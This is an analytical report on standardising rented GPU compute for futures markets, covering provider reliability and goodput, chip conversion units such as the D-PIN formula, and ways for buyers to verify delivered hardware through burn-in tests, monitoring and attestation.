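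Nanos and colleagues use a more detailed version of this formula. In one scenario they assume that a good provider's GPUs fail once per 25,000 hours and a weaker provider's once per 15,000. With hourly checkpoints and a spare machine ready, a failure at the good provider costs about 55 minutes. At the weaker one it takes an hour to notice the failure, an hour to repair it and longer to restart, for a total of 2 hours 45 minutes. Putting these values into the simple formula gives:

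| Job size | Goodput, good provider | Goodput, weaker provider |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs | 99.97% | 99.85% |
| 64 GPUs | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 GPUs | 96.3% | 81.7% |

The hardware and the repair crew are the same in every row. Only the size of the job changes.

For a 4,096-GPU training run, Nanos and colleagues estimate goodput losses of 6.1% at a typical provider in their Gold tier, 10.5% at a hyperscaler and 20.9% at a neocloud in their Silver tier. With equal GPU rents, the total cost is 10% higher at the hyperscaler than at the Gold provider, mainly because of support and setup, and 15% higher at the Silver neocloud. For inference on single servers with equal rents, total costs at the Gold and Silver neoclouds differ by less than 1%, even if a repair at the Silver one takes eight hours, because software sends users' requests to another server.

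The provider accounts for only part of these percentages. In the model, the Gold customer has software that moves work off a failing machine without stopping the job, while the Silver customer has to restart from a checkpoint. A Silver customer could close part of the gap by installing the better software. The hyperscaler's figure also includes 5% for the memory that its recovery software occupies.

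Nanos and colleagues also assume their failure rates, which they draw from tests and interviews, and they ask cloud customers to send in their records. Two Nvidia engineers, Hoffman and Smith (2026), write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. One failure a day among 10,000 GPUs is one per 240,000 GPU-hours, almost ten times rarer than Nanos and colleagues assume for a good provider. Both figures are illustrations and may count different events, but a tenfold gap would matter a lot to anyone pricing reliability.

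Measured data are fragmentary. Belotti and Chang quote Meta's older report on training Llama 3, in which GPU problems caused 58.7% of unexpected interruptions and host processors caused 0.5%. In their own records, from a fleet of more than 20,000 GPUs, one of four clouds had by far the highest rate of critical errors per GPU. A10 GPUs in a US region of another cloud had unusually frequent memory errors, so a provider's average error rate can mislead a buyer about a particular site.

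Newer hardware may widen the differences. Nvidia's NVL72 system joins 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*, in Semiconductor Engineering, cites a SemiAnalysis report that repairs took about ten times longer than in the previous generation. Nanos and colleagues count 64 GPUs as unavailable during an NVL72 repair, compared with 8 in an older server. This supports McBee's argument that complexity makes the operator more important.

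A company with good recovery software has less reason to pay extra for a reliable cluster. Amazon's software recovers a training job in 1 minute 45 seconds, compared with 15 minutes for a restart from a checkpoint, and Nanos and colleagues confirmed the shorter time on a small H200 cluster. In their initial tests, an open-source alternative, TorchFT, slowed comparable jobs by more than 10%.

### Costs and risks beyond the GPU

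Many jobs need large amounts of storage next to the GPUs. Nanos and colleagues surveyed customers who used between 2 and 25 terabytes per GPU. They estimate that a research cluster working with images and video costs 15% more at a Silver neocloud than at a Gold one with the same GPU rent, mostly because of storage. Storage speed also affects how quickly a failed job can restart.

Location matters most when the buyer has a lot of data to move. If a cloud charged 5 cents per gigabyte for data leaving it, moving a petabyte out would add $50,000, the price of 20,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each. A chatbot sends out so little text that the same fee would hardly matter, but its users may notice the delay if the server is on another continent. Legal limits can also rule out a site. In April 2026, Core42, a provider in the United Arab Emirates, had restrictions that kept anyone outside the country from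 renting GPUs at its sites there.

Software affects convenience and sometimes speed. Belotti and Chang report that one large cloud starts a new virtual machine with Modal's software in just under two minutes, while some neoclouds need more than five with their own standard software. This delay matters more for a service that adds GPUs many times a day as traffic rises than for a three-month training run that incurs it only once.

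Poor security can make an otherwise good cluster unusable. When Nanos and colleagues tested FPT Smart Cloud, a Vietnamese provider, missing network protections let them see every other customer's connections. In November 2026 Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said that only one of the neoclouds he had looked at separated customers well enough for him to consider it, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A 'Good Day' For Neoclouds*. A bank with customer records would reject a poorly protected cluster at any price, while a student training a small model on public data might use it for a modest discount.

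The length of a rental affects the value of each hour because setup takes up a larger share of a short rental. A month of tuning uses a third of a three-month rental but less than 3% of a three-year one. Silicon Data (2026) found that long contracts were not meaningfully cheaper than on-demand rentals and sometimes cost more, which it interprets as buyers paying to be sure of capacity. Long contracts can therefore carry a premium or a discount, depending on whether buyers worry more about a shortage than owners do about idle machines.

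How much notice a provider gives before taking back a GPU, and which customers have priority to keep theirs, matter to any job that cannot stop easily. A batch of documents to translate can wait, but a live service or a large training run would need a replacement at once. Availability guarantees also vary. A provider that promises 95% uptime can leave a cluster down for 36 hours in an average month without owing the customer anything.

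### What provider ratings add

SemiAnalysis tries to combine many of these differences in its ClusterMAX ratings. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers in September and gave 19 of them one of four medals, from Bronze to Platinum. CoreWeave and Nebius received Platinum, and Google Cloud and Oracle received Gold. The full test needs at least four servers, and SemiAnalysis says the reliability phase, in which testers simulate hardware failures, takes a few days.

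The ratings appear somewhat related to price. Nebius consistently charges more than others, according to the September edition. But medals change quickly. In April, SemiAnalysis gave Nebius, Fluidstack and Crusoe as examples of Gold-tier providers. By September, it had moved Nebius up to Platinum, Crusoe down to Bronze and Fluidstack to "Unavailable". SemiAnalysis had also raised its standards, so Crusoe's service did not necessarily get worse. Still, anyone who set a discount for each medal in April would have had the wrong one for all three companies five months later, and CME plans contracts that run for 36 months.

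An exchange could not simply adopt the ratings, because SemiAnalysis prohibits their use in derivatives without its written consent. The ratings also reflect the needs of a customer who wants a managed cluster with good support. A company with its own engineers might prefer a cheap Bronze provider.

### Which differences a contract could handle

A written grade suits features that the provider controls and that most buyers want above some minimum. A price adjustment suits features that cost roughly the same for everyone, such as those billed by the gigabyte. Neither works well when a feature's value depends on what the buyer plans to run.

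| Difference | Jobs it affects most | How a contract could treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the chip | Almost all | Grade |
| Slow chips, poor cooling, host settings | Large training runs and busy inference servers | Grade: minimum speed on standard jobs |
| Network type and cluster size | Training across servers | Grade: separate contracts for clusters and single servers |
| Separation of customers | Work with confidential data | Grade: minimum protections |
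| Notice and priority | Live services and long training runs | Grade |
| Failure rate and repair time | Large training runs | Grade: upper limits |
| Length of rental | Jobs with long setup or fixed deadlines | Price adjustment, revised often |
| Storage, data-transfer and support fees | Jobs with large datasets or few engineers | Price adjustment |
| Distance and legal limits on location | Interactive services and regulated data | Buyer's own job |
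| Goodput and MFU achieved | Mainly large training runs | Buyer's own job |

Nvidia already uses something close to a grade for speed. To pass its Exemplar Cloud validation, a cluster must reach 95% of the reference design's training speed. If value rises in proportion to speed, the permitted 5% shortfall is worth 15 cents on a $3.00 GPU-hour, or $109,500 a month for 1,000 GPUs. Traders could accept this difference, because the futures price would reflect the cheapest cluster that sellers could deliver. However, a single speed test doesn't show how often a cluster will fail over the following months.

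Modal keeps internal prices for each cloud's machines and adds a penalty to the price when it finds a problem with a type of machine or a region. It can do this because it knows what its customers run, whereas an exchange would have to choose one penalty for every buyer.

That is difficult for reliability because the fair discount depends on the size of the buyer's job. Under the assumptions in the goodput table, a company running a 1,000-GPU job should want a discount of about 15% from the weaker provider, or 38 cents on a rent of $2.50. For an eight-GPU job, the fair discount is about a third of a cent. The market discount will fall between the two and change with the mix of buyers. Nanos and colleagues note that inference companies already seek out spare capacity at lower-tier providers around the world. A surge in demand from these companies could shrink the discount even if the machines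 stayed the same.

An exchange can partly solve this by writing limits on failures and repair times into the grade, since the provider controls those, and leaving goodput to the buyer. Friedman instead treats goodput and MFU as part of the basis, which suits a company that runs similar jobs on the same cluster each month. If the company switches from inference to large-scale training, its basis will change even if the provider changes nothing.

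## Can different chips be converted into one unit?

An exchange's grade for H100s covers only H100s, but several companies and researchers want to express the hours of every chip in one unit. An H200-hour might count as 1.2 units and a B200-hour as some larger number, and a seller could meet the same contract with either. Such a unit needs a coefficient for each chip, but the right coefficient depends on the job, sometimes so much that which of two chips is faster changes from one job to another.

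### Why traders would want a common unit

Listing a separate contract for each chip splits trading among them. CME plans two contracts, the venue in Cyprus lists four, and each new chip needs another. Index publishers mostly treat each chip separately too. CF Benchmarks, for example, defines its reference product as a single H100 in the SXM format, rented on demand.

Contracts tied to one chip also become outdated. In *The Compute Market Is Building in the Wrong Order*, Friedman says Nvidia's chip cycle is roughly two years. CME Group plans expiries up to 36 months ahead. With a January 2027 launch, the longest H100 contract would expire in December 2029, seven years after the chip came out. By then, few people may rent H100s or want to trade their price. Friedman argues that nobody wants to write even a twelve-month contract on H100-hours without a rule for what happens when the market moves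 on to B200s. He considers exchanges the most exposed because they write chip names into their contracts, and index publishers the least exposed because they can simply add an index.

Traders can move from an H100 contract to a B200 contract without an agreed ratio, by closing one position and opening the other at market prices, so he overstates this point in saying they cannot.

Obsolescence is also the risk that an owner of H100s wants to hedge. Suppose the owner sells futures on a common unit at $3.00, with one H100-hour counting as one unit. By expiry, new chips have pushed the unit's price down to $1.50. The H100 uses more electricity than the new chips for the same work, so it rents for $0.80. The owner gains $1.50 on the futures and ends up with $2.30 per hour. H100 futures sold at $3.00 would have secured $3.00. An AI company that will rent whichever chip is the best value in 2029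 would prefer futures on the common unit, so a common unit suits users of compute better than owners and their lenders.

### How arithmetic and memory limit a chip

A GPU has to fetch numbers from its memory before it can calculate with them. The roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced in 2009, says that the slower of these two activities limits a job's speed. Let *F* be the chip's rated operations per second, *B* its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and *A* the number of operations that the job performs on each byte it fetches. Then

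maximum speed = the smaller of *F* and *B* × *A*.

*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its H100 and H200 figures from Nvidia's datasheets. Both chips have a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory and the H200 4.8 trillion, or 1.43 times as many. An H100 must therefore perform about 295 operations for each byte it fetches to reach its rated speed, and an H200 about 206.

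| Operations per byte | H100 limit (trillion operations a second) | H200 limit | One H200-hour in H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 168 | 240 | 1.43 |
| 250 | 838 | 989 | 1.18 |
| 600 | 989 | 989 | 1.00 |

The same language model on the same chip can move between these rows. To produce one token for one user, the GPU reads every parameter (commonly 2 bytes each) and performs about two operations with it, or one operation per byte. When it serves 50 users at once, it uses each parameter 50 times per read, which gives roughly 50 operations per byte, ignoring the memory traffic for each user's conversation. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic is more often the limit. The extra bandwidth of an H200 could therefore be worth 43% to a chatbot company with few users per GPU and nothing to a company training a model.

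An H200-hour can replace more than 1.43 H100-hours, because the H200 also has more memory, 141 gigabytes against the H100's 80. A 100-gigabyte model fits on one H200 but needs two H100s. If one copy of the model is enough to serve all of a service's users, an H200-hour replaces two H100-hours.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market within US export rules, shows how much the conversion rate between two chips can vary by job. It has 15% of the H100's rated arithmetic speed but 1.19 times its memory bandwidth. Under the roofline model, the H20 is faster for jobs that do fewer than about 44 operations per byte of data moved, and the H100 is faster for jobs that do more. For jobs limited by arithmetic speed on both chips, an H20-hour is worth only 0.15 H100-hours.

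In general, the relative speed of two chips in this model lies between the ratio of their arithmetic speeds and the ratio of their bandwidths. If the two ratios are close, using a single conversion coefficient introduces little error. If one is above 1 and the other below 1, which chip is faster depends on the job, and no fixed coefficient can be accurate for every job.

### Candidate units

The simplest candidate is rated arithmetic speed. DataCanvas, a Chinese company, bills customers in a unit equal to 312 trillion operations a second for one hour, according to Li and colleagues. An H100-hour and an H200-hour both come to 3.17 of these units, so the unit ignores the H200's extra memory and bandwidth. Rated speed also depends on the data. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second for data with a particular pattern of zeros, which most jobs lack, and the ordinary figure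 is half that. A conversion table that used the higher figure for one chip and the ordinary figure for another would be wrong by a factor of two.

Memory bandwidth has the opposite fault, since it would give a company training a large model an H20 in place of an H100.

Energy is easier to meter. ICE plans cash-settled futures on COIL, an index from the company NATIVX that normalises compute prices by energy. Li and colleagues give its unit as 20 kilowatt-hours of certified, delivered computing. An H100 or H200 running at its rated 700 watts uses that much in 28.6 hours. But energy is an input, so a new chip that does twice the work per kilowatt-hour produces no more units from the same energy. The price per unit would have to rise to reflect the improvement, so hedgers would still be exposed to hardware changes.

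Other proposals combine several features. China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud multiplies arithmetic speed by bandwidth and adjusts the weights to the task. Kohlenberg's *A Compute Commodity Clearinghouse* proposes a weighted sum: 50% for GPU arithmetic, 10% for the host processor, and 20% each for memory size and memory bandwidth. As Li and colleagues present it, the formula adds trillions of operations to gigabytes without putting them on a common scale. For an H100, the bandwidth term is 0.20 × 3,350 = 670 and the arithmetic term is 0.50 × 989 = 494.5, so bandwidth makes up 56% of the total despite its 20% weight. An H200-hour then comes to 1.25 units, assuming the same host. With bandwidth in terabytes a second instead of gigabytes, the same weights would give 1.02.

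The table applies these methods to two chips, with an H100-hour as 1.00. The last row uses Li and colleagues' own formula.

| Method | H200-hour | H20-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rated arithmetic speed | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| Energy at rated power | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic × bandwidth, before task adjustments | 1.43 | 0.18 |
| Kohlenberg's weighted sum | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| D-PIN formula, from datasheets | 1.26 | 0.75 |

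Benchmark scores use measured speeds instead of datasheet figures. MLPerf, the best-known set of AI benchmarks, fixes the model, the data and the required accuracy, so its results compare chips on the same work. However, each test yields its own ratio, and somebody has to decide how much each test counts. If a committee gave equal weight to a training test, on which the H200 scores 1.00, and a text-generation test, on which it scores 1.43, the H200's coefficient would be their geometric mean, 1.20. A company that only trains models would then pay 20% too much for an H200, and one that only generates text would pay 16% too little. Running the tests is also expensive, so Li and colleagues consider them suitable for periodic assessment but not for continuous metering.

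Cloud companies have tried common units before. Amazon once measured its ordinary processors against a 1.0–1.2 GHz chip from 2006 or 2007, then moved away from that unit as hardware changed. Microsoft has a similar scale but offers it only as guidance. An exchange would have to persuade competing providers to accept its conversion rates, which neither company had to do.

Li and colleagues write that CME and Silicon Data's futures use a "standardized compute unit" (SCU), equal to one H100 running for an hour at 16-bit precision, with preset coefficients for other chips. But for the contracts CME now plans, its August terms and CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* give each chip a separate index and count both in GPU-hours, with no coefficient. Li and colleagues may be describing an earlier design, since they also mention versions from May sized in SCUs.

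### The D-PIN unit

Li and colleagues propose the most detailed of these units in a paper revised in October 2026. They call it the D-PIN SCU to distinguish it from at least four other units abbreviated SCU. They work at KunlunMeta, a Shanghai company that runs D-PIN, a network of GPU servers housed partly in office buildings.

The calculation starts with the chip. With each feature measured relative to an H100,

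chip value = 0.35 × arithmetic + 0.20 × memory size + 0.25 × memory bandwidth + 0.15 × link bandwidth + 0.05 × energy efficiency.

For an H200, the weighted sum is 0.35 + 0.20 × 1.763 + 0.25 × 1.433 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1.26. A weighted sum credits a chip for strengths that a particular job cannot use, whereas in the roofline model the scarcer resource sets the speed. The H20's coefficient of 0.75 is right only for jobs with about 59 operations per byte.

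The next step adjusts for the connections between GPUs. A server with eight fully connected H100s starts with a factor of 0.95, so it counts as 7.60 units. The paper derives the factor from a second roofline, based on the number of operations a job performs for each byte it sends between GPUs. With a common method of exchanging results, a job needs at least about 1,923 operations per byte sent to reach the example server's rated speed. A job with 1,000 could reach at most 52% of that speed. The factor therefore depends on the job as well as the server, so two customers could get different numbers of units from the same machine.

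Finally, the system reduces the total when chips overheat, parts fail or other customers occupy the server. If the eight H100s run at 90% of their rated clock speed, the server counts as 6.84 units. This adjustment is the paper's most useful idea for a delivery contract, because a datasheet can't show a temporary slowdown. But the operator has to measure these conditions continuously, and the buyer has to trust or check the measurements.

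The five weights are still starting values based on industry experience. To calibrate them, Li and colleagues propose choosing the weights *α* that minimise

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ Σᵢ (log *s*ᵢⱼ − log *v*ᵢ·*α*)²,

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the measured speed of chip *i* on job *j* relative to an H100, *w*ⱼ is the importance of that job, and *v*ᵢ·*α* is the chip's weighted sum. Logarithms make the formula penalise percentage errors, so large chips don't dominate the result. They have not yet run this on a full set of measurements. It will also be hard to separate the weights, because newer chips tend to improve in arithmetic, bandwidth and efficiency together. And someone still has to choose *w*ⱼ, which is the same decision about whose jobs matter.

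The validation is limited to ten servers of eight GPUs at one site in Shanghai during August 2026, with a stated capacity of 59.5 units. Over 720 hours at 78% utilisation, that comes to 33,437 units, close to the roughly 33,000 billed. This checks the billing arithmetic, but almost any coefficients would produce a similar match, because capacity determines both figures. It doesn't test whether a unit on one chip does as much work as a unit on another. The measurements for the network factor come from a server of eight H100s, a chip that none of the ten servers uses.

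KunlunMeta also publishes coefficients based on internal benchmarks, and these differ greatly from what the formula gives.

| Chip, relative to an H100 | Rated arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Formula | Published coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.89 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| MetaX C500 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

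At $3.00 per unit, a server of eight MI300Xs would cost $35.31 an hour by the formula and $20.28 by the published coefficient, after the network factor. Li and colleagues treat such gaps as proof that datasheets cannot measure deliverable compute. They checked the MI300X's inputs against AMD's specifications, so a typing error is not the cause. But the paper doesn't rule out the untested weights as the cause.

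The benchmarks are unpublished, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients may include "supply-chain conventions". The Ascend's coefficient of 0.74 is well above its arithmetic speed and bandwidth relative to the H100. It could be right if the test jobs used the H100 inefficiently or depended mainly on memory size, but outsiders can't check. A higher coefficient also lets KunlunMeta bill more units for the same server.

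The paper discloses that the site's total mixes both kinds of coefficient. AMD's MI308X has the same memory as the MI300X but less than a fifth of its arithmetic speed. Yet the MI308X server counts as more units (8.50) than the MI300X server (6.76), because only the MI300X server has a coefficient from internal tests.

Li and colleagues prove that replacing the H100 as their system's reference chip preserves the relative value of any two chips if every feature is rescaled by the same amount. A real replacement chip rarely meets that condition. With the H100 as reference, an H200 is worth 1.26 H100s. With the H200 as reference and the same weights, an H100 is worth 0.84 H200s, so an H200 is worth only 1.19 H100s. An exchange that updated its reference during the life of a contract would move money between buyers and sellers.

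### Letting prices set the coefficients

An exchange could weight chips by rent instead of by technical measures. If an H200 rents for $3.60 and an H100 for $3.00, the H200's coefficient is 1.20. To keep other differences out of the ratio, an analyst would compare rentals with similar providers, locations and lengths, or estimate the effect of each by regression. The ratio would reflect everything renters care about, including software and scarcity, so no one would have to decide which benchmark matters.

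But the ratio will move as demand changes. Suppose the exchange fixes it at 1.20, and a boom in chatbots then raises the H200's rent to $4.20 while the H100's stays at $3.00. A unit delivered with H200s costs the seller $3.50, compared with $3.00 with H100s. Sellers will deliver H100s because they are the cheapest to deliver, and the common unit becomes an H100 contract in practice. If the H200's rent instead fell to $3.30, a unit delivered with H200s would cost $2.75, and the contract's price would follow the H200's rent.

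Frequent updates would keep the coefficient fair but make hedging harder. If the coefficient for an H200 were 1.20, a cloud company with 1,000 of them would hedge by selling futures for 1,200 units each hour. If the exchange later raised the coefficient to 1.40, the same chips would produce 1,400 units each hour, leaving 200 unhedged.

An index can have the same problem even without a named unit. Nodal Exchange (2026) plans futures on "blended" GPU price indexes for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. If an index pools H100s with H200s, changes in the mix of chips can distort it unless the publisher first converts them to a common unit.

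With cash-settled contracts on single chips, each company chooses its own ratio. A company that hedges its H200s with H100 futures decides how many to sell based on its own rental income. It bears the loss if the ratio changes, but no one else has to use the ratio it chose. An official coefficient matters much more when a seller may deliver different chips under one contract.

### What could NIST standardise?

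Friedman wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, to define a compute unit. The unit would combine weighted measures of arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth and energy efficiency, relative to a fixed reference. NIST would publish the weights, classify hardware without relying on vendors' product names, and develop tests of whether a seller delivered the promised capacity. Exchanges and regulators would still write the contracts. He compares the proposal to NIST's Handbook 44, which has set tolerances for fuel pumps, grain scales and other commercial measuring devices since 1949.

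The White House's AI Action Plan gives this idea some support by proposing work on the financial market for compute with NIST, the White House science office and a National Science Foundation programme. The CFTC describes the aim as ensuring that startups and academics have access to large-scale compute. The plan is not binding, names NIST as one of several partners and does not call for a unit of compute, though Friedman reads it as putting NIST in the lead. He cites no NIST project that followed from the plan. He expects NIST to need years of consultation and calibration, and he expects exchanges to launch first.

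China's national standard for metering distributed compute took effect on 1 November 2026. According to Li and colleagues, it covers datasheet figures, measurements taken while the hardware runs, and conversion between types of hardware. They had not yet compared their own unit with the standard's full text. China's official statistics still add up capacity by theoretical arithmetic speed, which is adequate for a national total but ignores differences that matter to a renter.

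NIST could specify how to measure each feature of a chip, which would settle many disputes, but measurement alone wouldn't determine how much weight each feature should get. A gas buyer usually wants heat, so energy content is close to what the buyer values. No single physical quantity comes as close for compute. Friedman is happy to let industry argue over whether bandwidth should get 25% or 30%, but the choice would affect how much renters pay. Moving five percentage points from arithmetic to bandwidth in the D-PIN formula raises the H200's coefficient by about 0.02. At $3.00 per unit, that adds about $47,000 to the monthly rent of 1,000 H200s. The same change raises the H20's coefficient by 7%.

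Friedman's order of events is also open to doubt. He calls NIST's role foundational to the wholesale power markets that emerged in the 1990s, but the law he cites gave NIST responsibility for smart-grid standards only in 2007. A reader who replied to his essay argues that electricity became interchangeable because grid operators such as PJM combined power from different plants into a standard delivered product. The reader argues that compute likewise needs software that sends each request to any suitable chip and guarantees speed and availability, so that contracts could refer to the service instead of the GPU. The reader makes this argument only for running trained models.

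*The Basis of Intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Cahill, agrees with Friedman that finance has moved ahead of standardisation. This is a serious problem for a contract that promises interchangeable chips, but a smaller one for CME's plan, which avoids conversion at the expense of each contract becoming outdated as its chip does.

### Software makes switching expensive

Even with a correct coefficient, not every buyer could accept every chip, because the chips need different software. Most AI code for Nvidia GPUs depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, while AMD has its own platform, ROCm. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are AI processors of a different design and need other compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for the chip. Common frameworks such as PyTorch hide some of these differences, but engineers often have to rewrite specially tuned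 routines and then check that the model still runs correctly and fast enough. Software may also help explain why the MI300X's published D-PIN coefficient is so far below its rated performance, though Li and colleagues don't establish the cause.

The cost of switching makes the fair discount depend on the buyer's size. Suppose moving a company's code to another chip costs $300,000 and then saves 60 cents per hour of equivalent work. The company would recover the cost after 500,000 chip-hours, which takes about three weeks with 1,000 chips but about seven years with eight. A small company that received AMD chips or TPUs under a futures contract might have to rent Nvidia GPUs elsewhere and resell what it had received.

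Software lock-in also weakens cash-settled hedges. If users could switch freely, they would move to TPUs when H100 rents were high, which would bring the two prices back into line. When switching takes months, the rents can drift apart, and H100 futures give poor protection to a company that uses TPUs.

A delivery contract could cover only Nvidia chips that run the same CUDA code, but it would then depend on one manufacturer. The exchange could list separate contracts for training and text generation, and set a coefficient for each chip in each contract. New chips could then be added to existing contracts. However, trading would be split by type of job, and the exchange would have to keep its benchmarks close to what customers run.

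## How can a buyer check that the promised hardware was delivered?

A contract on a single model of chip avoids the conversion problem, but the buyer still needs to know that the seller delivered that chip. Someone who takes 1,000 H100s for a month would want to check that the chips are H100s, that no other customer shares them, that they run at full speed, that the promised network connects them, and that they stay available throughout the month. Proving that the chips' answers are right is a separate problem. Hoffman and Smith warn that large clouds market their capacity as uniform even though the hardware varies and customers can't see its underlying state.

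### Testing a cluster before accepting it

The most direct check is to run demanding programs on the cluster first. SF Compute publishes a detailed example in its *Cluster Requirements*, which suppliers must meet to sell GPU clusters through its marketplace. An H100 server, for instance, needs eight chips in the SXM format, at least a terabyte of ordinary memory and eight 400-gigabit network adapters. Testers compare the machines with the purchase order, including whether the host processors show 128 logical cores or only 64.

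Then comes the "burn-in". For about a day, stress programs load the GPUs, host processors, memory and disks of every server. Once all the servers pass, the whole cluster exchanges data over its network for another one to five days, normally two. The thresholds include the following:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Uncorrectable memory errors | None |
| Slowing from heat or power limits under sustained load | None |
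| Data exchange among the GPUs in a server | Within 5% of the reference speed for that chip |
| Each port on the InfiniBand network between servers | At least 95% of its rated speed |
| Network capacity between two halves of the cluster | At least 90% of the theoretical maximum |
| Change in performance from start to end | Under 2%, though a documented miss may be acceptable |

If a server fails an essential test, the supplier has to fix it and repeat that stage. At the end, the customer countersigns a certificate that names the exact version of the requirements.

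Passing a burn-in test is good evidence about the chips, their speed and the network during the test. A 72-hour burn-in of 1,000 GPUs at $3.00 per GPU-hour uses capacity worth $216,000. That cost is reasonable before a three-year rental but heavy before a one-month delivery, because 72 hours is about a tenth of an average month.

The provider also knows when the test takes place, so it can keep other customers off the network that week and let them back on afterwards. Even an honest provider's cluster can get worse as parts wear out or a hot summer strains the cooling.

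### Monitoring and surprise checks

Continuous monitoring covers the period after the test. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU training cluster whose operators detect failures mainly from numbered error codes that Nvidia's driver writes to each server's log. Timestamped codes can show when a GPU failed and help establish how many hours the customer lost. They are less useful for detecting a machine that is slow but otherwise healthy. On a managed service, the provider usually keeps the logs, so the buyer depends on evidence from the provider it is checking.

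A renter can collect its own evidence by timing its job. If a training run slows from 2.25 million tokens a second to 2 million, the cause could be the hardware or the renter's own code. The renter can tell which by running a short benchmark that never changes. Running it at random times makes it harder for the provider to prepare.

Surprise checks work better when the seller has money at stake. Li and colleagues tie the frequency of spot checks on their network to what a provider could gain by overstating its capacity. In its simplest form, the idea is that a provider gains *G* by cheating if nobody notices, and loses a deposit *S* and the gain if a check catches it. With a probability *p* of being caught, cheating has a negative expected profit when

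*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *S*).

A provider that is paid for 1,000 GPUs at $3.00 per GPU-hour but delivers only 900 keeps an extra $219,000 a month. If it would lose a $2 million deposit when caught, a 10% chance of detection is enough to make this unprofitable. This assumes that a check can distinguish cheating from an ordinary fault, and that the provider cannot recognise the checking program and run it on its best machines.

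### Attestation by the chip

Recent data-centre GPUs can produce an attestation, a signed statement about their own identity and software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces the signatures back to the factory. Nvidia fuses a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a signed certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device. Further certificates link this one to Nvidia's root certificate, on which all the others depend.

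*EnclaveX* (2026) describes the check for Nvidia's Hopper chips:

1. The buyer's software sends the GPU a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot answer with an old report.
2. The GPU returns a report that contains this number and measurements of its firmware and settings. It signs the report with a key that it created at start-up and that its built-in key has certified.
3. The buyer's software follows the certificates from the start-up key to the built-in key and on to Nvidia's root. It should use its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
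4. It asks an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
5. It verifies the report's signature and compares the measurements with reference values for genuine firmware and drivers.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the check's result contains, including the chip's model, a unique identifier, its firmware and driver versions, and whether secure start-up is on. The list doesn't include speed, other customers using the chip, location or hours of use, so one of the overheated H100s that Belotti and Chang found running at half speed could have passed. Repeating the check every hour would show that the same chip was still responding, but not what it did between checks.

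An attestation report also doesn't prove by itself that the chip that produced it is running the buyer's job. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that links the two. The job runs in a protected virtual machine, and the links from the host to the GPU and between GPUs are encrypted. The GPU releases the session keys only after attestation succeeds. A buyer can use this setup only if the hardware supports it and the provider offers it.

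These checks require buyers to trust Nvidia, which issues the keys and certificates and supplies the reference values. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, buyers can verify a report locally instead of using the company's online service, but they still compare it with Nvidia's values. Intel runs a separate verification service that can handle up to eight GPUs in one request, but its design still relies on Nvidia's service to verify the GPUs. Nvidia also rents out compute, so some of its competitors may want another authority. Researchers have defeated some protections of this kind using physical access to the machines, which a cloud provider always has.

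Many rented GPUs offer no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a check that needs neither Nvidia's keys nor the provider's permission. A small program measures how long each processing unit on the GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The measurements showed one uniform memory on an older V100, two groups of 66 processing units on an H200, and two groups of 74 on a B200. A provider that substituted a V100 for a B200 would have to fake the B200's pattern.

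The same delays also fingerprint the individual chip. On one GPU they hardly changed during six hours at full load, so a renter could use them to detect a later swap. But Alpay and Alpay compared two different GPU models, and they rely on earlier research for the claim that two chips of the same model also differ. They did not test an H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H200. A renter could probably tell those two apart more simply by filling the memory, which is much larger on the H200.

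A buyer can also check the hardware's location by timing its replies. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds must come from within 79 kilometres. Combining measurements from 168 points placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. A quick reply is strong evidence of location because a provider cannot make the signal travel faster. The provider can, however, delay replies, which makes a slow one weak evidence, or refuse to run the program.

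### Inspectors and brokers

An inspector can count the servers in a building and examine the cabling, cooling and backup power, none of which appear in a chip's report. SF Compute can ask for a physical or virtual inspection. Inspections are more useful for deciding whether to admit a supplier than for checking a delivery, because they don't show which machines a customer will get next month.

A broker learns more by running the machines itself. SF Compute's suppliers hand over bare servers, without their own virtualization software, and give it access to the controllers that restart and reinstall them. SF Compute then loads its own software and controls how the network separates customers. This makes it much harder for a supplier to put a second customer on a GPU or exaggerate its uptime. The buyer now has to trust SF Compute's records instead of the supplier's.

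Compute Exchange, a marketplace that owns no GPUs, promises one service agreement for all providers and a baseline performance guaranteed by a benchmark called SiliconMark, according to its presentation *AI is Still Killing Innovation* (Bochev, 2025). The benchmark comes from Silicon Data, whose founder, Carmen Li, is also chief executive of Compute Exchange. CME plans to settle its compute futures on Silicon Data's indexes, so traders may want an independent party to check the tests.

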